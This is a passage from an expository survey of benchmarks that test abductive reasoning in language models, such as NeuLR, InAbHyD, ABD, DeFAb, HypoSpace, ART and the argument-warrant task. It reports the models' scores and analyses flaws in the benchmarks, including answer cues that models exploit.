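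Training on both domains gave much better results. A model trained on animals with rival rules and people without them scored 99.8% on people with rival rules, a combination that was not in its training data. It also scored 99.4% on Simple animals, where the shortcut based on repeated conditions doesn't apply. These results are the paper's best evidence that a model learned to find the nearly satisfied rule and identify the missing fact.

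No model trained on one domain gave an exactly correct answer in the other, but many of the errors were in form, such as "The Bob is small" from models trained on animals. When Young and colleagues ignored such errors, the model trained on the hardest animal items scored 36.5% on the hardest items about people. It scored 62.7% when they accepted any answer that named the right attribute.

### NeuLR: the same task with meaningless words

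Items like these still use ordinary words, and a language model may know that big things are often heavy. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?*, worried that such knowledge distorts the results and that models may have seen popular benchmarks in training. They built NeuLR, a set of 3,000 items with "neutral content", a third of them abductive. The items come from ProofWriter and from bAbI, a collection of simple reasoning puzzles. They replaced names, species and properties with random strings, so "Bob" might become "NP" followed by six arbitrary characters. In each abductive item, the model receives a theory and an observation and must give one short missing fact. Confirming that fact takes a proof of one to five steps.

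The chatbots of the time did badly. Without examples in the prompt, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 got 6.9% right, ChatGPT 11.5% and Google's BARD 7.6%. With one worked example, text-davinci-003 rose to 22.0%, the best result, while ChatGPT fell to 6.1%. The example may have helped little because its reasoning starts from the missing fact and runs forward to the observation, which confirms the answer without showing how to find it.

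Meaningless words probably did not cause the low scores. Xu and colleagues also gave the three models ProofWriter's abduction questions in their original wording, and without examples the scores were 8.0%, 11.6% and 11.0%. These are close to the NeuLR figures, although text-davinci-003 and BARD answered only 100 of the original questions each. ProofWriter's rules are also arbitrary, such as one that white people are smart and another that smart people are rough, so knowledge of the world gives little help with them.

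On AbductionRules, the same models scored from 23.3% (ChatGPT) to 75.0% (text-davinci-003). Adding three examples to the prompt lowered text-davinci-003's score to 35.0%. Without examples, only 50% of its answers came with a correct and complete explanation, so a third of its right answers lacked one. GPT-4 and Claude, which Xu and colleagues added to the comparison, scored 40% and 49% on AbductionRules and 35% and 38% on ProofWriter when asked directly. Salimi and colleagues found that by 2026 GPT-5.4 correctly answered 99.6% of AbductionRules items and 70.8% of NeuLR's abductive items.

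UniADILR, which Sheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, is also a formal abduction test, but it does not ask for a missing fact. In the prompt reproduced in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models in abductive reasoning, the model receives a set of sentences and a "hypothesis", and must identify the sentences that together support or explain it. The "hypothesis" is the observation, and the explanation is already among the given sentences. If the chosen sentences entail the observation, the full set does too, so nothing is missing. The task is then closer to picking out the leaves of a proof tree than to supplying a missing one.

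### Matching abduction with deduction

Without examples, the three chatbots scored between 59.0% and 87.4% on NeuLR's deductive part and between 6.9% and 11.5% on its abductive part. This gap may partly reflect differences between the items, since the deductive ones come from bAbI and need two steps, while the abductive ones come from ProofWriter and need up to five. Salimi and colleagues pooled results from three studies, including NeuLR, and found a median accuracy of 80.0% for deduction and 42.5% for abduction. They caution that few of the underlying experiments tested the same models under comparable conditions.

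In *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) used the same sentences for deduction and abduction. They started from the syllogism, an argument with two premises, and swapped the second premise with the conclusion, following Peirce's early scheme. For example, if everything from a bag is white and these balls came from the bag, one can deduce that they are white. Abduction starts from the same rule and the fact that the balls are white, and supposes that they came from the bag.

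In both tasks, the model reads a general rule and a statement about particular things, then chooses among a sentence, its negation, and "neither". In the abduction task it must pick the sentence that would explain the statement, and in the deduction task the one that follows from the rule and the statement. There are eight combinations of rule and statement.

| Rule | Statement | Would explain it | Follows |
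|---|---|---|---|
| All C are B | These A are B | These A are C | neither |
| All B are C | These A are B | neither | These A are C |
| All C are B | These A are not B | neither | These A are not C |
| All B are C | These A are not B | These A are not C | neither |
| No C are B | These A are B | neither | These A are not C |
| No B are C | These A are B | neither | These A are not C |
| No C are B | These A are not B | These A are C | neither |
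| No B are C | These A are not B | These A are C | neither |

Abe and colleagues filled these patterns with 27 sets of terms, giving 216 items for each task. For every combination, "neither" is the right answer in exactly one of the two tasks. A model that always mistook abduction for deduction would therefore score zero on abduction, and one that always answered "neither" would score 50% on each task. The model chooses from a list, so the test involves less generation than ProofWriter, though at most one of the listed sentences explains the statement.

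They tested four models, first without examples and then with eight solved ones in the prompt.

| Model | Abduction, no examples | Deduction, no examples | Abduction, eight examples | Deduction, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.0% | 33.8% | 29.6% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | 41.7% | 72.2% | 28.7% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 37.5% | 43.5% | 28.7% | 49.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 37.0% | 53.2% | 75.5% | 84.7% |

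Abduction was harder in all eight comparisons, although Abe and colleagues had expected it to be easier because it is closer to everyday reasoning. Only Llama-3-70B, when given examples, did better on abduction than always answering "neither".

Without examples, GPT-4 found the explanation in 90 of the 108 items that had one, but it never chose "neither" in the 108 items that had none. In 103 of those it chose the sentence that follows from the other two, although the prompt required the statement to follow from the rule and the hypothesis. It seems to have chosen sentences with some logical connection to the others, regardless of the connection's direction. Abe and colleagues replaced the word "hypothesis" with "reason", in case the original term suggested something that follows from a premise, but the scores barely changed.

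These results come from older models, including the June 2023 version of GPT-4, although the paper dates from 2026. A limit of ten tokens (word fragments) per reply kept the models from working through an item before answering.

Abe and colleagues also tested for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable. Based on the rule in each item, they labelled 66 items as consistent with common sense, 66 as inconsistent and 84 as neutral. A rule that everything made in the sweet restaurant is spicy, for instance, is inconsistent. On abduction, every model did worse on inconsistent items than on consistent ones, with and without examples. GPT-4 without examples scored 47.0% on consistent items and 34.8% on inconsistent ones, and the other gaps ranged from 1.5 to 15 points. The pattern was similar on deduction, except that Llama-3-8B scored the same on both kinds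 of item.

The gaps are all in the same direction, but each rests on few items, and GPT-4's 12-point gap amounts to eight questions out of 66. The labels probably also correlate with logical form, because replacing "all" with "no" tends to make a believable rule unbelievable. Rules with "no" may also be harder in themselves. Abe and colleagues do not report accuracy for each form of rule within each label, so their figures cannot separate the effect of belief from that of form.

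## Benchmarks that ask for a hidden rule or an exception

In tests of missing facts, the model is given every rule and has few candidates to consider. The ProofWriter theory about Anne, Charlie, Dave and Erin allows only 28 positive facts, but its seven attributes allow 441 rules of the form "anyone with these attributes also has that one", and negation or relations between people would add many more. Some of these rules only restate the observation, as "if the switch is on, the light is on" does for the lamp. A benchmark that hides a rule therefore needs to check entailment and consistency and also mark down rules that yield the observation but explain little.

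### A classification with parts missing

*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) introduces InAbHyD, a benchmark built from trees of categories. A program invents the categories, such as dalpists and gergits, so that a model can't rely on what it knows about real ones. Each category can have subcategories, members and properties. The program writes the tree in first-order logic, hides some of its statements and generates observations that the hidden statements would explain. Templates turn the result into English, and GPT-4o rewrites it more naturally. The model must supply the hidden statements, which are of three kinds.

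| Hidden statement | Given | Observed | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalpists are rainy | Amy, Pamela and Jerry are dalpists | All three are rainy | inductive |
| Jerry is a dalpist | Dalpists are liquid, rainy and brown | Jerry is liquid, rainy and brown | abductive |
| Dalpists are rompuses | Amy, Pamela and Jerry are dalpists | All three are rompuses | both |

An answer gets three scores. It is weakly correct if it explains all the observations, and strongly correct if it matches the hidden statements exactly. The third score, quality, rewards answers in which a few hypotheses explain many observations. For a set of hypotheses H and the set of hidden statements H*, it is

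q(H) = (average of n(h) over H) ÷ (average of n(h) over H*)

where n(h) is the number of times a hypothesis serves as a premise in the proofs of the observations. If H leaves any observation unexplained, q(H) is 0.

One of the benchmark's small trees looks like this:

```
dalpist          member: Jerry
├── rompus       member: Amy
├── sarper       member: Pamela
└── gergit       no known members
```

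Amy, Pamela and Jerry are all rainy. The hidden statement is "Dalpists are rainy", which appears in all three proofs, so the average for H* is 3.

| Answer | Uses | Average | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalpists are rainy | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Dalpists are rainy; rompuses are rainy | 3 + 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Rompuses are rainy; sarpers are rainy; Jerry is rainy | 1 + 1 + 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Rompuses are rainy; sarpers are rainy | Jerry unexplained | – | 0 |

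The second answer gets credit for Amy twice because either rule explains why she is rainy. Sun and Saparov appear to count redundant rules the same way. In their worked example, the five hypotheses are used ten times in total and the three hidden statements nine times, which gives a score of 0.67.

This ranking reverses the preference for cautious explanations. "Dalpists are rainy" implies that gergits are rainy, although nobody has observed one. The three statements in the third answer follow from that rule and the tree, so together they assume less and are at least as probable as the rule. Sun and Saparov defend their score with a Bayesian argument, which assumes that a theory has a higher prior probability if its proofs use fewer axioms. That assumption is reasonable only if the answers are competing explanations of why the three are rainy and cannot all be true together.

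They also compared the score with human judgment. Three people with graduate-level STEM degrees chose the best of three answers to each of 100 questions, and the majority's choice scored highest 79% of the time. A rule of thumb based on length picked the majority's choice 51% of the time. But the judges had instructions to prefer concise hypotheses, so the result doesn't show that they would have valued brevity unprompted.

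The tests covered seven models, including Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.4, with 100 questions for each setting. With one hidden statement and a one-level tree, every model scored above 80% on both weak and strong accuracy. Scores generally fell as the trees grew. With four levels, Gemma-3-27B explained the observations in nearly half the questions about a hidden membership, but in only about 10% of those about a hidden subcategory. A model may only need to search for a category with the right property to place a member, whereas the other tasks depend on the structure of the tree.

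Questions with several hidden statements were much harder. Going from one level to two raised the average number of given statements from 9 to 14 and of hidden statements from 3.0 to 3.5. Accuracy fell from above 80% to below 50% for every model in this comparison except GPT-4o. With four levels, questions had an average of 47 given statements, 20 observations and 6.6 hidden statements. Every model still explained all the observations at least 20% of the time, but scores for strong accuracy and quality were very low.

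The most common error at every height was adding unnecessary hypotheses. One model correctly answered that every gomper is rainy, then added that every dropant is rainy, which already follows because dropants are gompers. Models also reversed rules, repeated observations as hypotheses and named categories that were not in the question.

Eight solved examples in the prompt improved strong accuracy and quality on trees of three and four levels, but only when the examples had trees of the same height. Examples with one level and one hidden statement did not lead to significant improvement.

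Sun and Saparov also tested models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. Two such models, GPT-5.4 and o3, did better than Llama-3-70B on all three scores. Their weak accuracy was often nearly perfect on small trees, but their strong accuracy was clearly lower and fell faster as the trees grew. These models differ from Llama-3-70B in many other ways, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

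### Rules with exceptions

Unlike the rules in InAbHyD, many useful rules have exceptions. Most birds fly, but a flightless bird contradicts the rule that all birds fly, so observing one is anomalous in Aliseda's sense. A default rule avoids the contradiction by allowing exceptions, as in "if something is a bird and is not abnormal, it flies." A flightless bird then counts as abnormal, and the reasoner has to work out which things are abnormal.

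*ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) is a benchmark that asks a model to define the exceptions to a default rule. Each problem contains several "worlds" of 9 to 12 objects, which can have the properties P and Q and stand in the relations R and S. It also gives a default rule, such as "if x has an R-link to something with P, and x is not abnormal, then x has Q". The model must write one formula that defines "abnormal" for all the worlds. An answer is valid if the default rule then holds in each world.

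Suppose that in one world, a and c both have R-links to b, b has P, and c has Q but a does not. Then a must be abnormal. If a also has an S-link to something, the formula "x has an S-link" repairs this world. If another object, d, has an S-link too, the formula marks two exceptions when only one is needed.

Two easy formulas show why the benchmark needs further restrictions. The first, "x has an R-link to something with P but lacks Q", marks exactly the objects that break the rule. It is always valid and makes no unnecessary exceptions, but it only restates the failure, much as the weakest explanation restates the observation. Batzoglou prevents such answers by limiting the vocabulary. In one printed problem, the rule's conclusion concerns Q and S, while the formula may use only P and R. The second formula, "x has an R-link to something with P", copies the rule's condition. It is also valid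 in every world, because it makes an exception of everything the rule applies to.

The benchmark therefore also counts exceptions. For each world, a solver finds the fewest exceptions that would repair it if the abnormal objects could be chosen freely. The gap is the number of exceptions per world that the model's formula marks beyond this minimum. A single formula cannot always reach the minimum, so a gap above zero does not prove that a better formula exists.

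The problems come in three settings:

- **Full.** The model knows every fact, and whatever the world does not list is false.
- **Partial.** Some R-links and S-links are unknown. A formula is valid if at least one way of filling them in makes the default rule hold, and the score uses the filling with the fewest exceptions.
- **Skeptical.** Some links are again unknown, but the rule must hold for every way of filling them in. The score uses the filling with the most exceptions.

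The Partial setting resembles a consistency check, and the Skeptical setting resembles entailment. Both checks always finish because each world has a fixed, finite list of objects, so the solver Z3 can replace "every object" with that list and treat each unknown link as a variable. In the Partial setting, Z3 searches for values of the unknown links that make the formula work. In the Skeptical setting, it searches for values that make the formula fail, and the formula is valid if there are none.

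To build a problem, a program picks a formula, then generates worlds and repairs them. It then looks for simpler formulas that also work in every world and mark nearly as few exceptions. If it finds any, it adds worlds where they fail or need more exceptions. The planted formula is only a reference point, because a model may find a better one. Five worlds that the model never sees test whether its formula generalises. They come from the same generator but skip the search for rival formulas.

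Batzoglou tested eleven models on 600 problems between January and March 2026. The table shows seven of the models. Formula size counts the operators, predicates and variables in a valid formula.

| Model | Valid on given worlds | Valid on new worlds | Gap, given worlds | Gap, new worlds | Formula size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 62.2% | 1.05 | 2.24 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% | 69.7% | 1.30 | 2.37 | 12.3 |
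| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 95.9% | 80.6% | 1.55 | 2.64 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 82.2% | 1.51 | 2.54 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 24.8% | 0.42 | 1.37 | 65.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.5% | 64.8% | 1.84 | 2.85 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 19.0% | 3.04 | 4.01 | 6.9 |

The planted formulas mark about two exceptions per world, and the solver's minimum works out to 1.2 to 1.4. With a gap of 1 to 1.5, even the strongest models therefore marked about twice as many exceptions as necessary.

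GPT-5.4 had by far the smallest gap because it wrote very long formulas that fitted the given worlds case by case. Only 28.5% of its valid formulas also worked in the new worlds. Batzoglou also compared answers to the same problems and found that formulas no longer than the planted one remained valid 85% of the time, and longer ones 28%. But the longer formulas that remained valid gained fewer extra exceptions, 0.52 per world compared with 0.95.

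Validity on new worlds does not by itself show that a model found a good rule, because a formula that copies the rule's condition would always pass. Some of the short formulas may have stayed valid because they were broad, which would fit the large gaps of Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-Reasoner on new worlds.

The failures also depended on the setting. For Claude Opus 4.6, validity fell from 100% to 87% in the Full setting, and the formulas that stayed valid gained 1.34 exceptions per world. In the Skeptical setting, validity fell from 99% to 49%, but the formulas that stayed valid gained only 0.25. Batzoglou concludes that the main problem in the Full and Partial settings is extra exceptions, while in the Skeptical setting it is invalid formulas. The Partial results fit this less well, since Claude Opus 4.6's validity fell from 98% to 51% there.

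### How far an exception should reach

A valid exception can be too narrow or too broad. *DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) illustrates this with four birds, two of them penguins. The theory predicts that all four fly, and an observation about one penguin contradicts it. Exempting only that penguin leaves the wrong prediction about the other penguin. Exempting all birds also removes the correct predictions about the two that fly. Exempting penguins removes exactly the two wrong predictions.

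DeFAb's problems come from the Gene Ontology, a curated database of what genes and their products do. Depending on the problem, the model must supply a missing fact, a missing rule or an exception to a rule. For an exception, the model receives a theory, a prediction that follows from it and an observation that contradicts the prediction. A program adds the model's exception to the theory and recomputes what follows. It leaves out the observation, which could cancel the prediction by itself. The answer is correct if the contradicted prediction no longer follows and all the other original predictions still do. Any exception that meets this test gets credit, even if it differs from the one that the program originally removed.

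The first release has 225,507 problems, but only 123 ask for an exception. Cooper and colleagues tested six models on 336 problems: 150 with a missing fact, 150 with a missing rule and 36 with a missing exception. Each model answered every problem with two styles of prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol made no mistakes.

The other four models failed 1,054 times in 2,688 attempts, but few of the failures concerned logic. In 652 cases the answer did not meet the required form, and in 366 the model reached the output length limit. Only 36 answers were admissible but did not solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 133 problems with one prompt style and all 336 with the other, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 273 with the first style and 38 with the second. The scores of these four models therefore reflect output format more than reasoning.

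Perfect scores mean little here either, since simple symbolic programs also solved all 336 problems. Each of the release's 3.1 million rule conditions is a single fact about one entity, so an exception for the observed entity alone is enough. The checker does reject exceptions that are too broad. When Cooper and colleagues deliberately gave it sweeping exceptions for the 36 problems, every one removed the contradicted prediction, but the checker rejected the 34 that also removed other predictions.

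They are developing a harder version, in which each problem includes further entities. The model will see facts about these entities, but not which of them should share the exception. If W is the set of predictions that should go, the answer is correct only if

(predictions before) − (predictions after) = W

In the bird example, W contains the predictions that the two penguins fly, so only the exception for penguins passes. In October 2026 this version was still unfinished and had not yet been tested on any model.

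### Naming the rule that changed

Elenchos, the benchmark introduced in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026), gives a model a reference formal system and a second version whose rules may have been altered. The model must decide whether the rules have changed and, if so, identify the changes that explain the differences in behaviour.

One of the reference systems is the lambda calculus, a small formal language in which computing means applying functions to arguments. Applying a function means replacing its variable with the argument. For example, if a function takes x and returns "x x", applying it to N gives "N N". If an altered version gives "N x" instead, that one result proves that something has changed. The reader can detect the change by deduction alone, by working out the normal result and comparing the two.

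However, this result is consistent with at least two altered rules. The rule might replace only the first x, or it might leave x alone whenever x is an argument. Both would give "N x". Applying a function that returns "y x" to N separates them, because the first rule gives "y N" and the second gives "y x". To name the change, one has to think of both possibilities and find evidence that distinguishes them.

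Steiglechner and colleagues found that both frontier and weaker models often detected that a system had changed but had trouble identifying the altered rules. Performance fell substantially when several changes interacted, and models frequently identified only some of them. More reasoning brought modest gains, though the researchers describe this finding as preliminary.

### Listing every hypothesis that fits

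A single correct answer does not show whether a model has considered the alternatives. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, therefore ask for all the hypotheses that fit the data. They use puzzles small enough for a program to list every valid answer:

- In the causal puzzles, the model learns which parts of a system respond when someone disturbs one part, and proposes networks of causes that would produce those responses.
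- In the block puzzles, it sees a structure from above and proposes arrangements in which no block floats. If the view shows three stacks, each up to three blocks high, there are 27 possibilities.
- In the genetic puzzles, it sees whether each parent and the offspring have a trait, and proposes expressions built from "and", "or" and "not" that link them.

The model usually gives as many answers as there are valid hypotheses. Validity is the share of its answers that fit the data, and uniqueness is the share that do not repeat earlier ones. Recovery is the number of distinct valid answers divided by the number of valid hypotheses. The table shows recovery for three of the seven models.

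| Model | Causal, hardest original level | Causal, 160 hypotheses | Blocks, 27 hypotheses | Blocks, 125 hypotheses | Genetic, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 71.2% | 98.8% | 75.2% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 72.4% | 95.1% | 64.8% | 47.4% |
| Grok-4 | 99.8% | 57.7% | 99.8% | 79.2% | 36.5% |

On the two larger sets, every answer from these models was valid, so the lost recovery came entirely from repetition. Chen and colleagues explain such losses with a formula for independent draws. If there are M valid hypotheses and a model produces hypothesis h with probability p(h) on each of N draws, the expected recovery is

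(1/M) × Σ (1 − (1 − p(h))ᴺ)

A hypothesis with a probability of one in a thousand has only a 15% chance of appearing in 160 draws. A model that puts most of its probability on a few answers will therefore miss most of the other correct answers, even if it never gives a wrong one.

By the same formula, a program that picked each of the 160 causal networks with equal probability would on average find only 63% of them in 160 draws, because it would also repeat itself. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than this baseline, and Grok-4 did slightly worse. The baseline is lenient because the models' prompts included their earlier answers, so a careful reasoner could have avoided every repetition.

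The low scores on the genetic puzzles are harder to interpret. The program treats two expressions as the same only if they differ in simple ways, such as the order of their terms. It counts "x" and "x and (x or y)" as different hypotheses, although they always give the same result. Two yes-or-no inputs allow only 16 different functions, so any set of more than 16 expressions includes some that no experiment on the parents' traits could tell apart. Chen and colleagues treat such expressions as different mechanisms, but in formal logic they are the same hypothesis, so a model that gives only one of them has not missed any.

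Asking for more answers did not help on the hardest genetic puzzles. With three times as many draws, recovery fell by 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and changed by less than two for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4. In another test, none of the seven models found any valid expression with more than three operators. When Chen and colleagues asked for answers at each level of complexity in turn, Grok-4 found 17% of these longer expressions. This method raised total recovery for four models but lowered it for the other three, including GPT-5.

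### Abduction or induction?

These tasks are abductive in the broad sense that the model must find something that explains the data. Most of them also require induction, because the answer has to hold beyond the cases in the problem.

The labels in InAbHyD follow Peirce's early scheme, in which abduction infers a case and induction infers a rule. Sun and Saparov note that explaining observations traditionally counts as abduction, but they include induction in the same framework. The formal definition also allows this, since "Dalpists are rainy" meets all four conditions for an explanation if general rules are among the abducibles.

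The two kinds of hypothesis differ in what supports them. "Jerry is a dalpist" is supported by several properties of one individual and makes no claim about anyone else. "Dalpists are rainy" could explain why a single dalpist is rainy, but one case is weak evidence for the rule. Evidence from several branches of the tree supports the rule inductively and makes it more credible.

ABD also departs from the formal definition in that the hypothesis need not entail the observation. Calling an object abnormal only makes its lack of Q consistent with the default rule. Batzoglou relates the task to a form of fault diagnosis that looks for faults that would restore consistency. That is a recognised use of "abduction", though a looser one than completing a proof. The new worlds add an inductive test.

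Batzoglou distinguishes ABD from inductive logic programming, in which a program learns rules from labelled examples. In ABD, objects are not labelled as normal or abnormal, and the model is supposed to keep exceptions rare. Despite this difference in evidence, both tasks reward a rule that carries over to new cases.

DeFAb's missing facts fit the original definition best. Its exceptions would fit an inductive reading only if the data showed how far they should extend, and in the bird example the data do not. Cooper and colleagues stipulate that the exception covers penguins and point out that one observation could not establish this. A reasoner who had seen one flightless penguin would need to see more penguins or have some reason to think that being a penguin mattered.

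## Unstated premises in ordinary language

Everyday arguments rarely come with a written theory. Someone who says "It is raining, so you should take an umbrella" gives a reason and a claim but omits the premise that connects them, which makes the argument an enthymeme. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, supply the missing premise "it is bad to get wet".

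That premise makes the argument sensible but not valid. Deriving the claim also requires assuming that the listener is going outdoors, that an umbrella keeps the rain off and that a raincoat would not do. Adding "If it is raining, you should take an umbrella" would make the argument valid in one step, but it explains as little as "if the switch is on, the light is on" did for the lamp. Tests without written rules therefore usually rely on people to judge which premise is plausible.

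### What happened in between

*Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduces ART, which is built from five-sentence stories. The beginning and ending of a story serve as two observations, and the model must choose or write a hypothesis about what happened in between.

In one example, Carl goes to a shop desperate for flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. The options are that the cashier was rude and that the shop had only corn tortillas. If one knew nothing about Carl's errand, the rude cashier would be the better guess. The tortillas explain his mood only in combination with what he came for. Bhagavatula and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule:

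P(h | O₁, O₂) ∝ P(O₂ | h, O₁) × P(h | O₁)

The first factor on the right measures how strongly the hypothesis and the beginning lead to the ending, which is a looser version of entailment. The second measures how plausible the hypothesis is given the beginning. Instead of this second factor, the formal definition has only the consistency condition, which both of Carl's options would satisfy.

Some crowdworkers saw both observations and wrote a plausible hypothesis, a short sentence about what probably happened between them. Others wrote the implausible hypotheses by changing a few words in these sentences so that the story became unlikely or inconsistent. The training set has about four plausible and nine implausible hypotheses per story.

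Wrong options written on request may share a style that reveals they are wrong, so a program filtered the pool over 50 rounds. In each round, it trained BERT, a 2018 Google language model, on a random part of the data and ran it on the rest. Where BERT scored the right hypothesis higher, the program could replace the pair with another from the same story that BERT separated less clearly. The program made fewer replacements in later rounds. The test set keeps one pair per story.

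Filtering cut BERT's accuracy from over 88% to 68.9%, while the majority vote of human judges was right 91.4% of the time. Part of the drop reflects the weaknesses of the model used for filtering. When Bhagavatula and colleagues filtered with OpenAI's first GPT model, GPT's accuracy fell to 52.6%, but BERT still reached 72.0%. Newer models do considerably better than BERT.

Some cues survived, since a BERT given only the hypothesis and none of the story still scored 59.5%, about nine points above guessing. It is also unclear whether the final test set requires the joint reasoning that Carl's story illustrates, because a BERT that matched the hypothesis to each observation separately scored as well as one that processed them together. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) uses these items to compare people and models, but keeps only those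 whose two options differ in length by at most one word, so that participants cannot use length as a clue.

Writing a hypothesis was harder than choosing one. Human judges accepted 42% of the hypotheses written by a version of GPT-2 trained on ART, and 45% when the model also received representations of commonsense knowledge about the events. They accepted 96% of the hypotheses people wrote.

### Choosing the warrant of an argument

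The philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the term "warrant" for the statement that justifies the step from a reason to a claim. Warrants are hard to collect because people fill the same gap differently, and when earlier researchers asked annotators to write down missing premises, the answers varied widely in depth and content. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) narrows the choice to two candidate warrants.

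One example is the argument that declawing cats should be illegal because cats need their claws for defence and instinct. The first step is to reverse the claim and find an assumption, or "warrant", under which the same reason supports it. If most house cats don't face enemies, the need for defence is no objection to declawing. The second step is to change this "alternative warrant" as little as possible so that it supports the original claim, which gives "most house cats face enemies". The model is given the reason, the original claim and both warrants, and must choose the warrant that connects the reason to the claim.

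Crowdworkers applied the process to 5,000 reader comments from New York Times debates. They marked and summarised the reasons and wrote the warrants, and other workers checked the results. Many comments were excluded because they took no side or because nobody could connect the reason to the opposite claim. The final set has 1,970 items.

The correct warrant need not be true. One commenter argues that marijuana is not a gateway drug because milk isn't one either, even though most people drink it as children. The correct warrant is "milk is similar to marijuana", a bad analogy that the argument relies on. The task therefore tests enthymeme repair, which Woods distinguished from abduction, and gives no credit for judging whether the added premise is believable.

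The 173 people who tried a sample of the questions averaged 79.8%, and those with extensive training in reasoning averaged 90.9%. The best system Habernal and colleagues built scored 56.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### How cue words produced a high score

BERT seemed to close most of this gap a year or two later. In the best of 20 training runs, it scored 77%, less than three points below the average person. Niven and Kao found this surprising because the arguments require knowledge nobody had given the model, such as that Google is a search engine. Among the items BERT classified easily, they noticed that certain words in the warrants, especially "not", seemed to guide its choices.

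They measured such cues by coverage and productivity. A word's coverage is the share of items in which it occurs in exactly one of the two warrants. Its productivity is the share of those items in which that warrant is correct. Across the whole data set, "not" has a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. Someone who picked the warrant with "not", and guessed when both or neither contained it, would be right about 57% of the time.

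On the test items alone, productivity is only 52%, so the same rule would score barely above chance. BERT must have used other cues as well. To test the warrants alone, Niven and Kao removed the reason and the claim from every item and trained BERT again. Its best run still scored 71%, even though there was no argument left to complete. Restoring only the reason raised the best score by four points, and restoring only the claim raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to the 71% to account for BERT's 77%. That sum is suggestive at most, since it compares the best runs of unstable models and the gains need not add up.

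Their next experiment gives much stronger evidence. Because the alternative warrant supports the opposite claim, negating the claim makes the wrong answer right. In one item, the reason is that nobody is forced to use Google, and it stays the same in the mirrored copy. The rest changes:

| | Original item | Mirrored item |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
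| Right warrant | Rival search engines don't send their users to Google | Rival search engines all send their users to Google |
| Wrong warrant | Rival search engines all send their users to Google | Rival search engines don't send their users to Google |

Niven and Kao added a mirrored copy of every test item. Each warrant is right once and wrong once, so a model can't find the answer from the warrant's wording alone. A model that ignored the claim and got 77% of the original items right would get 23% of the copies right, and 50% overall. BERT, trained on unmirrored items, averaged 50% on the combined set, with a best run of 53%. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension.

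Habernal and colleagues had come close to this discovery. When they added items with the opposite claim to their training data, their models did no better than guessing. They blamed the similar wording of the opposing claims, but more likely the added items cancelled the cues the models had relied on.

Any multiple-choice test of abduction can fail in the same way, because whoever writes the wrong options leaves cues in their wording. A high score is therefore weak evidence until tests show that a model given only the options does no better than chance. Mirroring is a stricter check because the model must change its answer when the observation changes. It also removes cues in the options for every model, whereas ART's filter mainly removed those that BERT could use. It does not remove all cues, however, since BERT rose above chance again when Niven and Kao also trained it on mirrored items.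 They attribute this to word patterns that link claims to warrants.

### Assumption questions from entrance exams

Professional examiners also ask for missing premises. *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) contains 6,138 questions, mostly from the LSAT and the GMAT, the admission tests for American law and business schools. Each question has a short passage and four options. Of the 1,000 questions in the test set, 11.4% ask for a necessary assumption, which the argument needs to work, and 3.0% ask for a sufficient assumption, which would make the argument logically valid if added.

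Suppose someone argues from the four statements about the lamp that the light is on. The assumption "Someone has fitted a new bulb" is sufficient but not necessary, because an old bulb may also work. "There is a bulb in the lamp" is necessary but not sufficient, because the bulb may be dead. "The bulb works" is both. Sufficient assumptions satisfy the entailment condition in the formal definition of an explanation, but necessary ones may not. A solver that looks for explanations could therefore reject the answer that examiners want when they ask for a necessary assumption.

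Another 8.4% of the questions ask for an explanation in Peirce's sense. In one of them, drivers who always use headlights have fewer collisions than those who use them only in poor visibility, yet laws requiring headlights at all times do not reduce collisions. The answer is that only very careful drivers use headlights when the law doesn't require it. The remaining questions ask for flaws, main points, parallel arguments and so on, so a score on the whole set is a weak measure of abduction.

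Experts wrote the questions, but the answer options still contained cues to the correct answer. Yu and colleagues trained models on the options alone and put the test questions these models could answer into an "EASY" set. The best language models of 2020 did well on that set but scored close to chance on the remaining questions, while graduate students did about equally well on both. The questions came from open websites and books, so newer models may have seen them in training.

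LogiQA is a similar collection. According to *Fact-driven Logical Reasoning for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2021), its 8,678 questions come from China's civil service examinations, and experts translated them into English.

### Regenerating a premise from the goal

In *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information*, Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues (2022) ask a system to write a missing premise itself, with no answer options that could give it away. They start from entailment trees, which are proof trees written in plain English, and remove one premise. The system must regenerate it from the goal and the remaining premises. Most of the trees come from EntailmentBank, a collection about elementary science, but they also wrote 100 trees about everyday conduct. For example, if the goal is that taking a neighbour's property without permission is wrong, and a premise is that doing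 so is stealing, the missing premise is that stealing is wrong.

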